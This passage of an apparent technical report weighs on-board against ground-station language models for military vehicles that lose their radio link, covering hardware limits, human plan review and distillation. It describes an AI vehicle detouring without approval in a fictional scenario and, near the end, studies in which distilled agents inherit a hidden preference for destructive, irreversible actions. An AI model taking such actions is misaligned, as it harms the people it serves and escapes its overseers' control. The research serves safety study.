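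In two of the 12 completed missions, the robot failed to detect an obstacle and someone briefly took manual control. Only ten of the 14 missions therefore succeeded without someone taking over. During an outage, nobody could have done so.

The same team flew a drone with a small distilled model on its own computer. As far as they know, this was the first time a language model running entirely on board had planned a drone's flight. It carried out three of its four orders correctly on the first attempt. The other order was "I heard of construction in the northern parking lot. Check," and the planner confused the southern parking lot with the northern one.

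Ravichandran and colleagues write that the user could easily correct this with a follow-up command. That is probably true if the drone is in radio range and somebody is watching. During an outage, nobody could see or correct the mistake. The drone might return with pictures of the wrong car park and a report that there was no construction, and someone might then send a truck into the northern car park.

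Automatic checks like SPINE's would probably have passed the plan, since both parking lots were on the map. A back-brief would very likely have exposed the error, because the person who had just asked about the northern parking lot would have read the word "southern".

Four drone orders and 14 ground missions are too few, and too different, to compare success rates, but the causes of failure are more useful. The robots with the server-based model failed because of the link and their position estimates, while the drone failed because its model misread the order. Small models make more planning mistakes than the large ones they imitate, so moving the model on board replaces some link failures with misreadings when nobody can review them.

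### Questions, cancellations and newer orders

A person on the link can also answer questions. In *Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation* (2026), a drone had to fetch medicine from a box and take it to an injured person, but its cameras saw several boxes. It asked the operator aloud whether to take the red one. With such questions, the system succeeded in every real-world trial. Without an operator to ask, the drone would have had to guess, wait or return without the medicine. A larger model would not have helped, because nothing in the order identified the box.

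Hepworth and colleagues describe a fictional casualty evacuation in which the vehicle offers the commander three routes. The commander chooses one, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the travel time. The vehicle gives a back-brief and leaves. Later, a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7% to the travel time. The vehicle's message fails to get through, and it takes the detour without approval. The commander's approval arrives when the vehicle is already partway through it.

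Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working much as it does between people, but the scenario ends well because they wrote it that way. The order covered when to report but not what to do if the report didn't get through, so the vehicle had to decide for itself whether "notify me" meant "wait for my answer". If the back-brief had listed that assumption, the commander could have settled it in one sentence before departure.

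Cancellation is simpler and probably more important. If the patient at the aid post dies, or another vehicle delivers the blood first, a commander with a link can send "return", and the vehicle stops taking unnecessary risks. Without a link, the vehicle may cross the ridge to carry out an order that no longer has a purpose. A better on-board model would not solve this, because the news would not reach it either.

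A newer order can also replace an earlier one, and the vehicle cannot tell whether silence means that nothing has changed. An expiry time on each order helps, because the vehicle can switch to its lost-link behaviour once the order expires. When an outage ends, delayed messages may arrive out of sequence. For example, an approval for the ridge road sent at 16:20 could reach the vehicle after an instruction to return sent at 16:40. Numbering the orders and having the vehicle ignore any older than the latest one received prevents it from following the outdated approval, and this doesn't require a language model.

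The command post also collects reports from everyone else. Another unit may have crossed the ridge an hour ago and found the surface washed out, or seen people watching the road. Barnes and colleagues similarly note that humans will usually know more than software agents about changing strategic objectives. None of this information reaches the vehicle during an outage.

An outage can also leave several vehicles interpreting the same order separately. Suppose two trucks, a few kilometres apart, each carry half the blood. A ground-station model interprets the order once and plans for both. With on-board models, the first truck might take the ridge road while the second waits, or both might take it and be easier to notice. Identical models would not prevent this, because each truck has different sensor data and may have received a different last message. If the trucks can still reach each other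 by short-range radio, one can plan for both.

Because all the vehicles share one interpretation of the order, they all make the same mistake if the ground-station model misreads it and the reviewer approves the misreading. One correction can fix all of them, but only while the link works.

### If someone captures the vehicle

A vehicle that can re-interpret its order has to carry the order, a map and enough background to make sense of both, and whoever captures the vehicle may be able to read all of it. A vehicle that depends on a ground-station model also reveals the location of the aid post if captured, because its stored route ends there. But it does not need to store the commander's priorities, the reasons behind them or the alternatives.

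Good orders explain their reasons, but storing those reasons on the vehicle risks exposing them if it is captured. Half a sentence on why to avoid the ridge road would help an on-board model at the bridge, but a captor could read it too. Encryption protects stored files while the computer is off, but a running model needs them in readable form. The vehicle can carry only the information the trip requires and delete it afterwards, which limits what a captor can learn but gives the model less to work with.

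A captor could also copy the model's weights and test at leisure how it interprets particular orders. If the developers trained the model on real orders, it might reproduce parts of them. The loss is smaller if the developers made very few changes to a model that anyone can download. A ground-station model's weights stay at the command post or on a distant server, where capture is much less likely.

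### When the reviewer is in a hurry

A defender of the on-board model can argue that an outage removes less protection than the procedure suggests, because real reviews would be rushed. Barnes and colleagues accept that human agreement with an agent's decisions may be impractical when events move fast. Outages could make the rush worse, because when jamming lifts, five vehicles may report at once to the same officer, each with a revised plan and a deadline.

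Evidence on time pressure comes mainly from other fields. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. Half the images had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' results overall, but about 7% of the time an expert abandoned a correct estimate for the AI's incorrect one. The time limit made these errors larger but not more common. Experts relied more on the AI under time pressure, and more experienced experts relied on it less.

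At the command post, the question is whether adding a person improves on the model alone. A hurried reviewer who leans toward the model's answer adds little, and one who changes plans can make them worse. In He and colleagues' experiment, all three plans that started out correct got worse on average when people could edit them. For the simplest plan, which set and changed an alarm, the share of correct results was 95% and 89% in the two groups that could not edit, and 75% and 82% in the two that could.

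Suppose the model gets a share *m* of its plans wrong, the reviewer fixes a share *c* of the wrong ones, and spoils a share *s* of the good ones. Review reduces the number of bad plans only if

m × c > (1 − m) × s

If the model gets 5 plans in 100 wrong and a hurried reviewer fixes a fifth of those, review removes one bad plan. Spoiling just over 1% of the 95 good plans would cancel that gain. The better the model gets, the fewer good plans a reviewer can spoil before review does more harm than good. However, the formula counts every error equally, and catching the one plan that would reveal the aid post is worth causing a few late deliveries.

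Time pressure also varies. At the bridge, the vehicle has 50 minutes to spare, and a review like the one in the battery pilot would take three or four minutes. The commander has no need to hurry, so losing the review matters. If the vehicle had only five minutes to spare, the review would be poor even over a perfect link. An on-board model helps most when time is that short, which is also when losing the review matters least.

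Time pressure matters much less for cancellations and newer orders, because a commander with no time to read a plan can still send "stop", even over a very slow link.

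## What model fits on the vehicle, and how fast it answers

An engineer choosing an on-board model has to check that it fits in the vehicle's computer and answers in time. The engineer can check both roughly before anyone buys hardware, using the computer's data sheet and a little arithmetic.

### Memory

The parameters, also called weights, usually take up most of the memory:

weight memory (GB) = parameters (billions) × bits per parameter ÷ 8

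A model with 3 billion parameters needs 6 GB at sixteen bits and 1.5 GB at four.

The model also needs working memory. It stores intermediate results for every token it has processed or generated so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for the next one. This store, the key-value cache, grows in proportion to the context, which includes the order, the map, the vehicle's data and the answer so far.

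cache (bytes) = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that Meta lets anyone download, has 28 layers (successive processing stages), each with 8 key-value heads that work in parallel. For each token, every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, this takes about 115 kB of memory per token, so a context of 2,000 tokens takes only 0.23 GB.

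Long contexts need much more memory. The drone interface in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* put descriptions of all 98 available commands into every request, about 23,000 tokens in total. On Llama-3.2-3B, the key-value cache for that many tokens would take 2.6 GB, more than the model's weights at four bits.

Older designs need far more cache. LLaMA-2-7B uses about 0.5 MB per token, and its sixteen-bit weights take over 13 GB. In *BitNest* (2026), a 16 GB computer could fit a context of only about 2,000 tokens alongside those weights. The paper's method for running models faster in less memory raised the limit to about 10,000.

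### Speed

A dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, has to read all its weights from memory each time it generates a token. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read memory, therefore sets a ceiling:

highest speed (tokens per second) = memory bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ gigabytes read per token

The model also has to read the prompt before it can write anything. It processes many prompt tokens in one pass over the weights, so its reading speed is limited by how fast the processor calculates. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter. *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026) found that on a small NVIDIA robot computer, long answers ran into the memory limit, while long prompts with short answers came close to the processor's calculating limit.

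total delay = prompt tokens ÷ reading speed + answer tokens ÷ generation speed

Take a computer with a bandwidth of 100 GB/s that sustains 10 trillion operations per second, a prompt of 2,000 tokens, and a plan of 200 tokens (about 150 words). With dense models at four bits, the best possible times are these:

| Parameters | Weights | Highest speed | Reading the prompt | Writing the plan | Total |
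|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.5 GB | 67 tokens/s | 1.2 s | 3 s | About 4 s |
| 10 billion | 5 GB | 20 tokens/s | 4 s | 10 s | 14 s |
| 100 billion | 50 GB | 2 tokens/s | 40 s | 100 s | 140 s |

At the broken bridge the vehicle has 50 minutes to spare, so even an answer that takes 140 seconds would be useful. For re-interpreting an order, memory is probably a tighter limit than speed, because a model that doesn't fit in memory can't run at all. In 2023 CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, named processing speed as the main constraint on AI that runs on board, which is true of software that has to steer around obstacles.

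Repeated queries and long reasoning can use up the spare time, though. A planner may query the model again after every new observation, and ten queries to the 100-billion-parameter model would take 23 minutes. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which *EdgeReasoning* (2025) identifies as especially hard for robot computers. If the 10-billion-parameter model wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before its plan, writing both would take 110 seconds, instead of 10 for the plan alone.

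A long prompt slows both stages. With the 23,000-token interface, the 3-billion-parameter model would need at least 14 seconds to read the prompt. It would then have to read 2.6 GB of cache as well as 1.5 GB of weights for each new token, which would cut its top speed from 67 tokens a second to about 24. Most of the prompt never changes, so the model could read that part once before departure and keep the cache, if the vehicle has enough memory.

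A model can fit on the vehicle and answer fast enough but still not be good enough. *Agentic Harness* tested three open models of up to 8 billion parameters on a laptop. Two passed two of eight missions each, and the third passed one. By shortening the list of commands, the paper found that the failures came mainly from the models' own errors rather than the length of the prompt.

### Mixture-of-experts models

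A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into many smaller parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The computer must still hold all the parameters, since the next token may need different experts, but it reads only the active ones.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. At four bits per parameter, it takes up 15 GB of memory, like any model of that size, but reads only about 1.5 GB per token. With 100 GB/s of memory bandwidth, it can generate at most 67 tokens a second, compared with 6.7 for a dense model of the same size, so a 200-token plan takes at least 3 seconds instead of 30.

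The measured advantage is about threefold, while the formula predicts about tenfold. NVIDIA recorded 218 tokens a second for this model on its T4000 robot computer, and 68 for Qwen3 32B, a dense model of similar size. Both speeds are above the ceiling for one request at four bits, so they are presumably totals for several requests running at once. That would explain the smaller gap, because several requests can share one pass over a dense model's weights, but in this model they tend to use different experts.

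Totals like these overstate the computer's speed if the vehicle has only one order to interpret. NVIDIA reports that its Thor computer runs a Mistral 3 model at 52 tokens a second for a single request and 273 for eight requests at once, or about 34 for each. *Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators* (2025) also found that handling more requests together makes each one take longer. The single-request speed is therefore the right number for a vehicle.

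Mixture-of-experts models save time but not memory, so they suit a ground vehicle with a large computer better than a small drone.

### Computers that vehicles can carry

NVIDIA's Jetson series is the usual choice for running language models on robots. The table combines its published specifications with the formulas above. It assumes that the weights may fill half the memory, which leaves room for the cache, the operating system and the camera software. At four bits per weight, a computer can then hold about one billion parameters for each gigabyte of memory, or about 8 billion in 8 GB.

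| Computer | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Largest dense model | 200-token plan, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano Super | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | Up to 25 W | 8 billion | 8 s |
| AGX Orin | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 15–60 W | 64 billion | 31 s |
| Thor T3000 (due early 2027) | 32 GB | 273 GB/s | Roughly half the T5000's | 32 billion | 12 s |
| Thor T4000 | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–70 W | 64 billion | 23 s |
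| Thor T5000 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W | 128 billion | 47 s |

Leaving half the memory free makes room for a robot's other software, which is often large. NVIDIA reports that some robot makers trimmed theirs by up to 15 GB, which let them move from a 64 GB computer to a 32 GB one.

Camera software also competes for memory bandwidth. *Memory Bandwidth, Not FLOPs* (2026) tested a way to reduce the amount of data an image-analysis program moves through memory. The change made part of the program up to 4.7 times faster on an original Orin Nano with 68 GB/s of bandwidth, but at most 1.8 times faster on a desktop card with 448 GB/s. A language model and a camera program running together on a small computer would probably slow each other down.

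Prices and masses are harder to compare. NVIDIA says the Orin Nano Super kit launched at $249. The company's Thor data sheet gives the size of the two larger modules, 100 by 87 mm, but not their mass or price. A module's mass alone would understate the installed mass, because a vehicle builder has to add a carrier board, cooling and a case.

In August, NVIDIA (2026) announced the Orin Nano 2, the next small module in the series, with twice the inference performance of its predecessor, or the same performance for 40% less power. It still has 8 GB of memory, so it should answer faster than the current version but not hold a larger model. StorageReview gives its release date as the first half of 2027.

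### Measured speeds

Real computers fall short of the ceiling, and the gap grows as the number of bits decreases. *BitNest* includes baseline measurements on the Orin NX, a Jetson small enough for a drone that also has about 102 GB/s of bandwidth.

| Computer | Model | Bits | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin NX, 8 GB | Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 16 | 10.6 |
| Orin NX, 8 GB | Llama-3.2-3B | 8 | 32 | 14.0 |
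| Orin NX, 16 GB | LLaMA-2-7B | 16 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Orin NX, 16 GB | LLaMA-2-7B | 8 | 15 | 7.8 |

Halving the precision from sixteen bits to eight increased the speed by only about 30%, when it should have doubled it. The computers reached between two thirds and four fifths of the speed ceiling at sixteen bits, and about half at eight. *BitNest*'s own method was somewhat faster, at around 16 tokens a second for the smaller model and 9 for the larger.

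Running at four bits doesn't seem to bring the speed any closer to the ceiling. NVIDIA reports 9 tokens a second for a 9-billion-parameter model on the Orin Nano Super. The model would not fit in the board's 8 GB at eight bits, so it presumably ran at about four, where the ceiling is 23 tokens a second. It therefore seems sensible to plan for about 40% of the ceiling. At that rate, the 10-billion-parameter model would need 25 seconds to write its plan instead of 10, which is still quick enough at the bridge.

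Software makes a large difference too. *Cloud to Edge* (2026) measured about 9 tokens a second for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a Jetson Orin's graphics processor, slower than *BitNet*'s sixteen-bit result for a model twice the size. A Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobby computer, generated 0.3 tokens a second without an accelerator, so a 200-token plan would take about 11 minutes.

An accelerator narrows the speed gap between a Raspberry Pi and an Orin Nano Super. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) timed a small model that reads both images and text. The model generated 16.3 tokens a second on a Raspberry Pi with an accelerator and 24.9 on an Orin Nano Super, using about the same energy per token.

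Some models that should fit don't run at all. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) tried to move four small models, built to make structured decisions about drone missions, from a Mac to the RB3, a computer for drones. Three never answered a question there, each for a different reason unrelated to size. In a related comparison, the same model file ran 12 to 17 times slower on the RB3 than on the Mac and changed some of its answers. The changed answers are the more worrying result for anyone who approves a model based on desktop tests. The paper recommends using a desktop computer only as a first filter, then testing the exact model file on the board it will run on.

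### What the computer costs in flight time

Suppose the drone in the blood delivery uses 200 W to hover, and its computer draws 25 W. The computer then takes 11% of the 225 W total, which shortens a 30-minute flight to a little under 27 minutes. According to *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026), on-board electronics usually get about 5% to 15% of a drone's power. The computer's 11% is within that range, but it leaves little for the cameras and radio.

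Carrying the computer can take more power than running it. With the same rotors, the power needed to hover rises roughly as mass^1.5. On a 2 kg drone, 200 g of computer, cooling and case adds about 15%, or 31 W, whether or not the model is running. The added mass and the computer's own electricity use would together cut the flight time by about 22%.

Generating a plan uses far less energy than hovering while waiting for it. At *BitNest*'s 0.95 joules per token for the 7-billion-parameter model, a 200-token plan takes 190 joules, about as much as one second of hovering. Waiting in the air for 25 seconds uses 5,000 joules, so a drone that can land while the model runs should usually do so.

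The ground vehicle has much more power to spare. Unlike the drone, it uses no energy to hold itself up when it stops, and even a T5000 at its full 130 W draws little compared with the vehicle's motors, which typically draw kilowatts. It therefore makes sense to run the larger model on the ground vehicle, which carries the blood, and have the drone send it pictures over their short-range link.

### Is the on-board model slower than a server?

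A server generates tokens much faster than a vehicle's computer, but the request and the reply have to cross a network. Ravichandran, Hounie and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention*, which presents PRISM, their method for distilling a robot's planner into a small model. They timed 60 queries to a distilled Llama-3.2-3B on a wheeled robot and, under each of two network conditions, 60 queries to GPT-4o.

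Over a wired connection, GPT-4o took an average of 3.64 seconds to answer, with a standard deviation of 2.25 seconds. When the team added 100 milliseconds of delay in each direction to imitate satellite internet and mesh radio, the average rose to 4.90 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.73 seconds. The on-board model's average was within 200 milliseconds of GPT-4o's wired average, and its times varied less.

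Adding 0.2 seconds of delay to each round trip raised the average response time by 1.26 seconds, probably because each query involves several exchanges with the server. Because response times varied widely and each condition had only 60 queries, the true increase could be from about half a second to two seconds.

The test favored the on-board model by running it on the wheeled robot's graphics card, which has nearly three times the memory bandwidth of the Orin NX on the team's drone. If generation accounts for most of the delay, the same model would take roughly ten seconds on the drone, and GPT-4o would be faster even over the slower connection.

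But the test also favored the server, because it added delay without reducing the data rate. On a link jammed down to 1 kbit/s, a 20 kB description of the map takes 160 seconds to send, far longer than either model needs to answer. The on-board model is therefore much faster on a bad link, but little or no faster on a good one. Its steadier response time helps on either link, because the vehicle can work out how late it can safely start planning.

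### Sharing small models between computers

Several small computers may be able to do a job too large for any one of them. Ravichandran's team put the whole planner on one robot, while *AERIS* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of flying a drone by spoken-style instructions into roles that can run on different computers.

One role uses models of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters to describe what the camera sees, and others detect objects or pick out landmarks mentioned in the instructions. A reasoning role turns their output into a decision with fixed fields, such as the next waypoint, speed and altitude. Conventional software checks each field's type and range, and a controller running 50 times a second flies the drone. A scheduler records which computer hosts each role. When a computer becomes overloaded or slow, the scheduler moves as few roles as possible to another one.

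The system makes a new decision every two seconds. If a decision arrives late or fails the check, the controller keeps using the last valid one. In simulation, a cycle took 1.42 seconds on average. The average was 1.63 seconds in crowded airspace, where at least one cycle in twenty took longer than two seconds.

Lou and colleagues also tested how much the sharing helps. Without the ability to move roles, the average cycle rose to 1.60 seconds, execution errors rose from 1.9% to 5.1%, and the share of flights that reached their destination fell from 20.5% to 18.3%. Replacing the mix of specialised models with a single small one reduced that share to 17.1%. These effects are modest, while removing the part that tracks the current step in the instructions had a much larger effect, reducing the share to 5.0% and lengthening the cycle to 4.55 seconds.

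Even the full system failed about four times in five on unfamiliar routes. On a separate set of unfamiliar routes, it succeeded 25.8% of the time, compared with 81.7% for human pilots. Its main weakness was recovering after it missed a landmark, and a vehicle has to do something similar when its plan fails.

In the blood delivery, the drone could run the model that describes pictures and send the ground vehicle a sentence instead of a photograph. The vehicle could then run the model that re-interprets the order. But interpretation would depend on the link between the two. If the link dropped, the vehicle could reasonably reuse its last decision for two seconds, but after ten minutes of doing so it could drive into the river.

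The two real flights in *AERIS* did not test that dependence either. In one, a drone streamed video to a ground station that ran the models, and in the other, a ground station coordinated a group of very small drones. So there is evidence for sharing work among computers at the edge, but little yet for sharing it among vehicles under jamming. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), an account of where civil drone computing is heading, still lists how to share edge, cloud and mobile computing as an unresolved problem.

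### When a frontier model might fit

GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* (2026) estimates that memory limits will keep systems as capable as today's frontier models from fitting on board most drones for "at least one to three years." The estimate assumes that current hardware constraints and trends in model efficiency hold. It covers only whether a drone could physically carry such a model. GovAI, an AI policy research institute, adds that models will also need to perform tasks better and answer faster to be useful in operations.

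The range is wide, and much of the uncertainty comes from the word "most". Frontier developers don't publish the sizes of their models, so this estimate assumes a round trillion parameters. At four bits the weights fill 500 GB. A computer with 8 GB has about 4 GB to spare for them, so a model of equal ability would have to be 125 times smaller, or about seven halvings. The size would have to halve every five months to get there in three years, or roughly every seven weeks to get there in one. A T5000 with 64 GB to spare needs only three halvings, or one a year over three years.

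The ground vehicle could therefore carry a model of that ability well before the drone does. GovAI similarly expects the most sophisticated autonomy to appear first on computers away from the vehicle and on small numbers of large, expensive systems, while cheap mass-produced drones have less sophisticated autonomy.

GovAI also judges today's large models too slow for many fast-paced drone tasks and unproven under variable conditions. Speed matters little for a parked vehicle with 50 minutes to spare. Reliability matters more, because a larger model that misreads the order does as much harm as a small one. GovAI thinks militaries will probably still field less robust systems where the stakes are lower, including in non-lethal uses, and a blood delivery would be one of those.

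A model that fits on the vehicle may still be unavailable. The leading American companies keep their weights private and, in GovAI's assessment, may refuse to let their models run in combat zones because the weights could be stolen. They also put little effort into making models efficient enough to run outside data centres. Open-weight models avoid both problems, but the best ones are Chinese, so the U.S. military must choose between those and American ones that may be worse at interpreting a commander's order.

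## Distilling a small model to read orders

Llama-3.2-3B fits on a small drone's computer, but without further training, it plans poorly. Given a map and an order, it often breaks the format the robot needs or writes a valid plan for the wrong task. The usual remedy is distillation, in which the small model learns from a large one.

PRISM is a useful case because Ravichandran and colleagues tested it on real robots that take orders in ordinary language, and because it needs very little human work.

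### How PRISM makes its training data

PRISM starts from a planner that already works with a large model, such as SPINE with GPT-4o. The planner receives its map as text and returns its actions as text, so a language model can generate the whole exchange without a robot or a simulator.

1. GPT-4o invents a place and a list of tasks to do there. The place consists of regions a robot can travel to, objects it can see from them, and the connections between them.
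2. PRISM hides a random part of the place, so the planner starts with an incomplete map.
3. The large planner chooses an action. PRISM works out from the full map what a robot would have seen next, and the planner uses that to choose again.
4. The run ends when the planner declares the task done or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. PRISM discards the runs that reach the limit.
5. Llama-3.2-3B trains on the remaining runs, 3,200 of them in SPINE's case.

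One of the invented places is a seaside boardwalk, and one of its tasks is the question "Is there a lamppost providing light near any benches?" The imaginary robot starts at one end with much of the map hidden. GPT-4o writes that the robot has no route to the lamppost and has it map its surroundings, which reveals the next stretch of boardwalk, which has benches. The robot moves there and explores, and the map now connects that stretch to two benches and the lamppost. GPT-4o writes that the lamppost "likely" lights the benches, then answers yes.

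The final answer drops the "likely", although nothing in the run established where the light falls. PRISM still keeps the run as good training data because it finished. It removes runs that never end, but has no step to remove those that end in a wrong or overconfident answer. That matters a great deal for commander's intent, because a run will pass the filter even if the teacher misreads an order and neatly carries out its misreading.

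### The training objective

Training adjusts the student to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −(1/N) × Σᵢ Σₜ log p(aᵢₜ | sᵢ, hᵢₜ)

N is the number of runs, sᵢ is the task in run i, aᵢₜ is the action the teacher took at step t, and hᵢₜ is everything the planner had seen and done up to that point. The probability p is the student's chance of producing that action. Training aims to make the student as likely as possible to do what the teacher did at every step. A step adds about 0.1 to the sum if the student gives the teacher's action a 90% chance, and about 4.6 if the chance is 1%.

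The formula measures agreement with the teacher, whether or not the teacher was right. It also doesn't account for the consequences of a disagreement. If the student chooses the ridge road where the teacher chose the valley, the penalty can be the same as for a harmless difference, such as inspecting two objects in the other order.

PRISM uses LoRA, a common technique that keeps the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. The add-on has well under 1% as many parameters as the model, so training takes little compute, and engineers can merge it into the model afterwards without slowing it down.

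### Success rates

Ravichandran and colleagues distilled three planners. SPINE sends ground robots and drones to map and explore real places, SayCan directs a simulated arm to sort coloured blocks into bowls, and LLM-Planner does household chores in a simulator.

| Planner | Untrained Llama | Distilled Llama | GPT-4o | Distilled as a share of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPINE | 13.5% | 92.0% | 98.1% | 94% |
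| SayCan | 10% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| LLM-Planner | 1.8% | 15.5% | 16.5% | 94% |

The paper's main result is that distillation raises the small model to "over 93%" of GPT-4o's performance. Like the figures in the last column, this is a share of the teacher's score rather than a success rate. The distilled household planner reaches 94% of its teacher's score but still fails more than five times in six. Because the share only measures how closely the student matches its teacher, an engineer also needs to know how well the teacher performs. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a stronger teacher would probably produce better students, although a 3-billion-parameter model may not be able to imitate everything a much stronger one does.

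To test which steps matter, the team removed two of them, one at a time, and ran each version on eleven tasks. The full method succeeded on 90.9% of them. When the training data showed the whole environment from the start, success fell to 63.6%, and the student failed on tasks that needed many rounds of planning. When the team kept runs that had timed out, success fell to 45.5%. In parts of those runs, the teacher repeats an action that isn't working, and the student copied this behavior.

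The group's earlier attempt had much the same weakness. Before PRISM, Ravichandran and colleagues distilled the same Llama model from runs on maps of places their robots had visited, but they could not yet generate long runs. GPT-4o produced a correct plan for all eleven specifications, the distilled model for 72.7% and the untrained one for 9.2%. The tasks were all short, which favoured the distilled model. It still struggled to plan over several rounds and often failed to respond properly when the map changed. The drone that confused the northern and southern parking lots was running a model from this early work.

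The blood vehicle has to respond to a changed map at the bridge. PRISM's hiding step probably helps, because it trains the student to revise a plan when new information arrives. But the step hides things that exist, so the student practises finding roads and objects it didn't know about, whereas the broken bridge makes a road on the map unusable. SPINE accepts messages that delete a connection, so an engineer could generate training runs in which a route disappears partway through.

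### Orders that leave something out

PRISM comes closest to testing whether a planner can read intent when it compares fully specified tasks with under-specified ones. A fully specified task, such as "Inspect the car", names the object and the action, while an under-specified task, such as "I want a shady place to read", leaves the planner to infer them. The tests also separate mapping, or finding out what is in an area, from exploration, in which the robot must also find its way through unknown ground.

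| Task | GPT-4o | Distilled Llama | Untrained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping, fully specified | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Mapping, under-specified | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Exploration, fully specified | 100% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Exploration, under-specified | 83.3% | 75% | 0% |

The untrained model failed every under-specified task, so nearly all of the student's ability to infer what people want, at least in a form a robot can use, came from distillation. When the order left something out, the student's mapping score fell 10 points, while GPT-4o's did not fall. Both models' exploration scores fell, GPT-4o's by slightly more. The student still scored lower on exploration, 75% against 83.3%, but that gap is about one task, since the whole test had only 15 exploration tasks.

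These numbers are encouraging for a model that runs on a drone, but none of the tests used military orders. The hardest request is arguably from a user who is about to show children round the lab and asks whether anything there is dangerous. The planner has to reason about the user's purpose to work out what children might touch. But the request has no deadline or competing demands, and a poor answer would do little harm. The blood delivery order is difficult because the planner has to weigh a time limit, a preference that can be overridden and an absolute prohibition against each other.

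SayCan's tasks come nearer to that. They include instructions to sort every block into a bowl of a different colour, or to spread the blocks as evenly as possible. The student matched GPT-4o on these, but both models succeeded only half the time.

An example from the earlier work suggests how a distilled model could break a prohibition. The team asked the models which places on a map a drone could not see from the air. GPT-4o named a building's interior and an area under trees. The distilled model named both and an open field. In the blood delivery, following "do not reveal the post" requires the same judgement about what is visible from where. A vehicle that treats an open field as cover would break the instruction while appearing to follow it.

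### What a student takes from its teacher

PRISM's student model picked up its teacher model's skill but also its weakness at spatial reasoning. Ravichandran and colleagues expect it to pick up unsafe behaviour too, since even the best large models can produce harmful robot actions. They suggest adding separate safeguards now and building safety into the distillation later.

Removing the bad examples from the training data may not be enough. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher to prefer deleting files and accounts over reversible steps such as archiving. The teacher then wrote plans for harmless jobs, such as listing records. The team threw out every plan that contained a deletion word or called a destructive tool, and trained students on the rest.

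When the student was Llama-3.2-3B, the model PRISM uses, it chose a destructive action first on 16.6% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 3.6% before training. In a second test, where the student could investigate before acting, 40.9% of its attempts ended with something destroyed, compared with 25.0% for the untrained model. The effect was erratic, and three training runs of the same small student gave rates of 28.0%, 21.8% and 0.0% on the first test. Control experiments with a larger student suggest that fine-tuning of any kind causes part of the effect in the first test, but that most of the effect in the second comes from the teacher.

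The students mostly obeyed explicit bans. On tasks that forbade destruction, they broke the ban 0% to 3% of the time in nearly every test, with one exception at 14.1%. The teacher's preference appeared where the instructions left a choice. In the blood delivery, a distilled model would probably obey "do not use the ridge road" more reliably than "avoid the ridge road if possible", because the second order leaves room for whatever the teacher tends to do, perhaps finishing the trip whatever the risk.

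In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) found a similar effect with even more innocuous training data. They made one teacher more willing to accept a risk of human harm and another less willing, then trained students only on each teacher's correct answers to ordinary science and reasoning questions. On tests that set a business goal against a risk to people, one student model avoided the harmful option 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the other. The effect appeared consistently with one family of teachers but was weaker with a second, where one student hardly changed. In later safety training, supervised learning from example answers made the distilled students less cautious. Preference training, which rewards better answers over worse ones, made them more cautious but did not close the gap.

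Both experiments used teachers that researchers had deliberately biased, so the effect of an ordinary teacher like GPT-4o should be smaller. But nobody could have found the problem by reading the training data, and that also applies to ordinary teachers. An engineer therefore has to check how the teacher behaves on ambiguous orders before training a small model to copy it.

Students can also be narrower than their teachers. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that a programming model distilled from Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept its teacher's full range of actions but relied more heavily on a few of them. The student's behavior was also more uniform when it succeeded than when it failed, so relying on fewer actions may be harmless or even useful on routine work. But a vehicle whose usual approach has just failed might need more variety.

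### Limits that change the plan

If a model trains only on routine cases, it may never see an instruction that rules out the obvious plan. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *SLoSa*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on correct plans for four kinds of planning puzzle, such as stacking blocks and loading a ferry. Three versions of the model trained on equal amounts of data but different kinds of problem. They then tested the model on 200 problems, each with a constraint such as tightening one nut before another.

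| Training problems | Plans that reached the goal | Share of those that broke a limit | Reached the goal within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 17.5% | 80.0% | 3.5% |
| Limits, half of which change the plan | 56.0% | 5.4% | 53.0% |
| Limits that always change the plan | 59.5% | 0.8% | 59.0% |

The model trained on problems without limits usually ignored the limits stated in every test problem. Xu's team built the most useful problems by solving a puzzle with conventional planning software, then adding a limit that ruled out that solution but left another one open. A model trained on these problems can't succeed by repeating the obvious plan.

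SPINE's training data looks more like the top row. GPT-4o generated 25 tasks for the boardwalk, and none of them includes a limit, a deadline or a priority. PRISM instructs GPT-4o to write tasks that request specific information without naming the objects involved. These tasks give a model good practice at inferring a goal, but none at respecting a restriction.

SPINE's planner also has no action for waiting, which may be the right choice at the bridge for the first 50 minutes. It can map, inspect, explore, travel, or end the task with a message to the user. That message is the closest it can come to asking for help, but nobody receives it during an outage.

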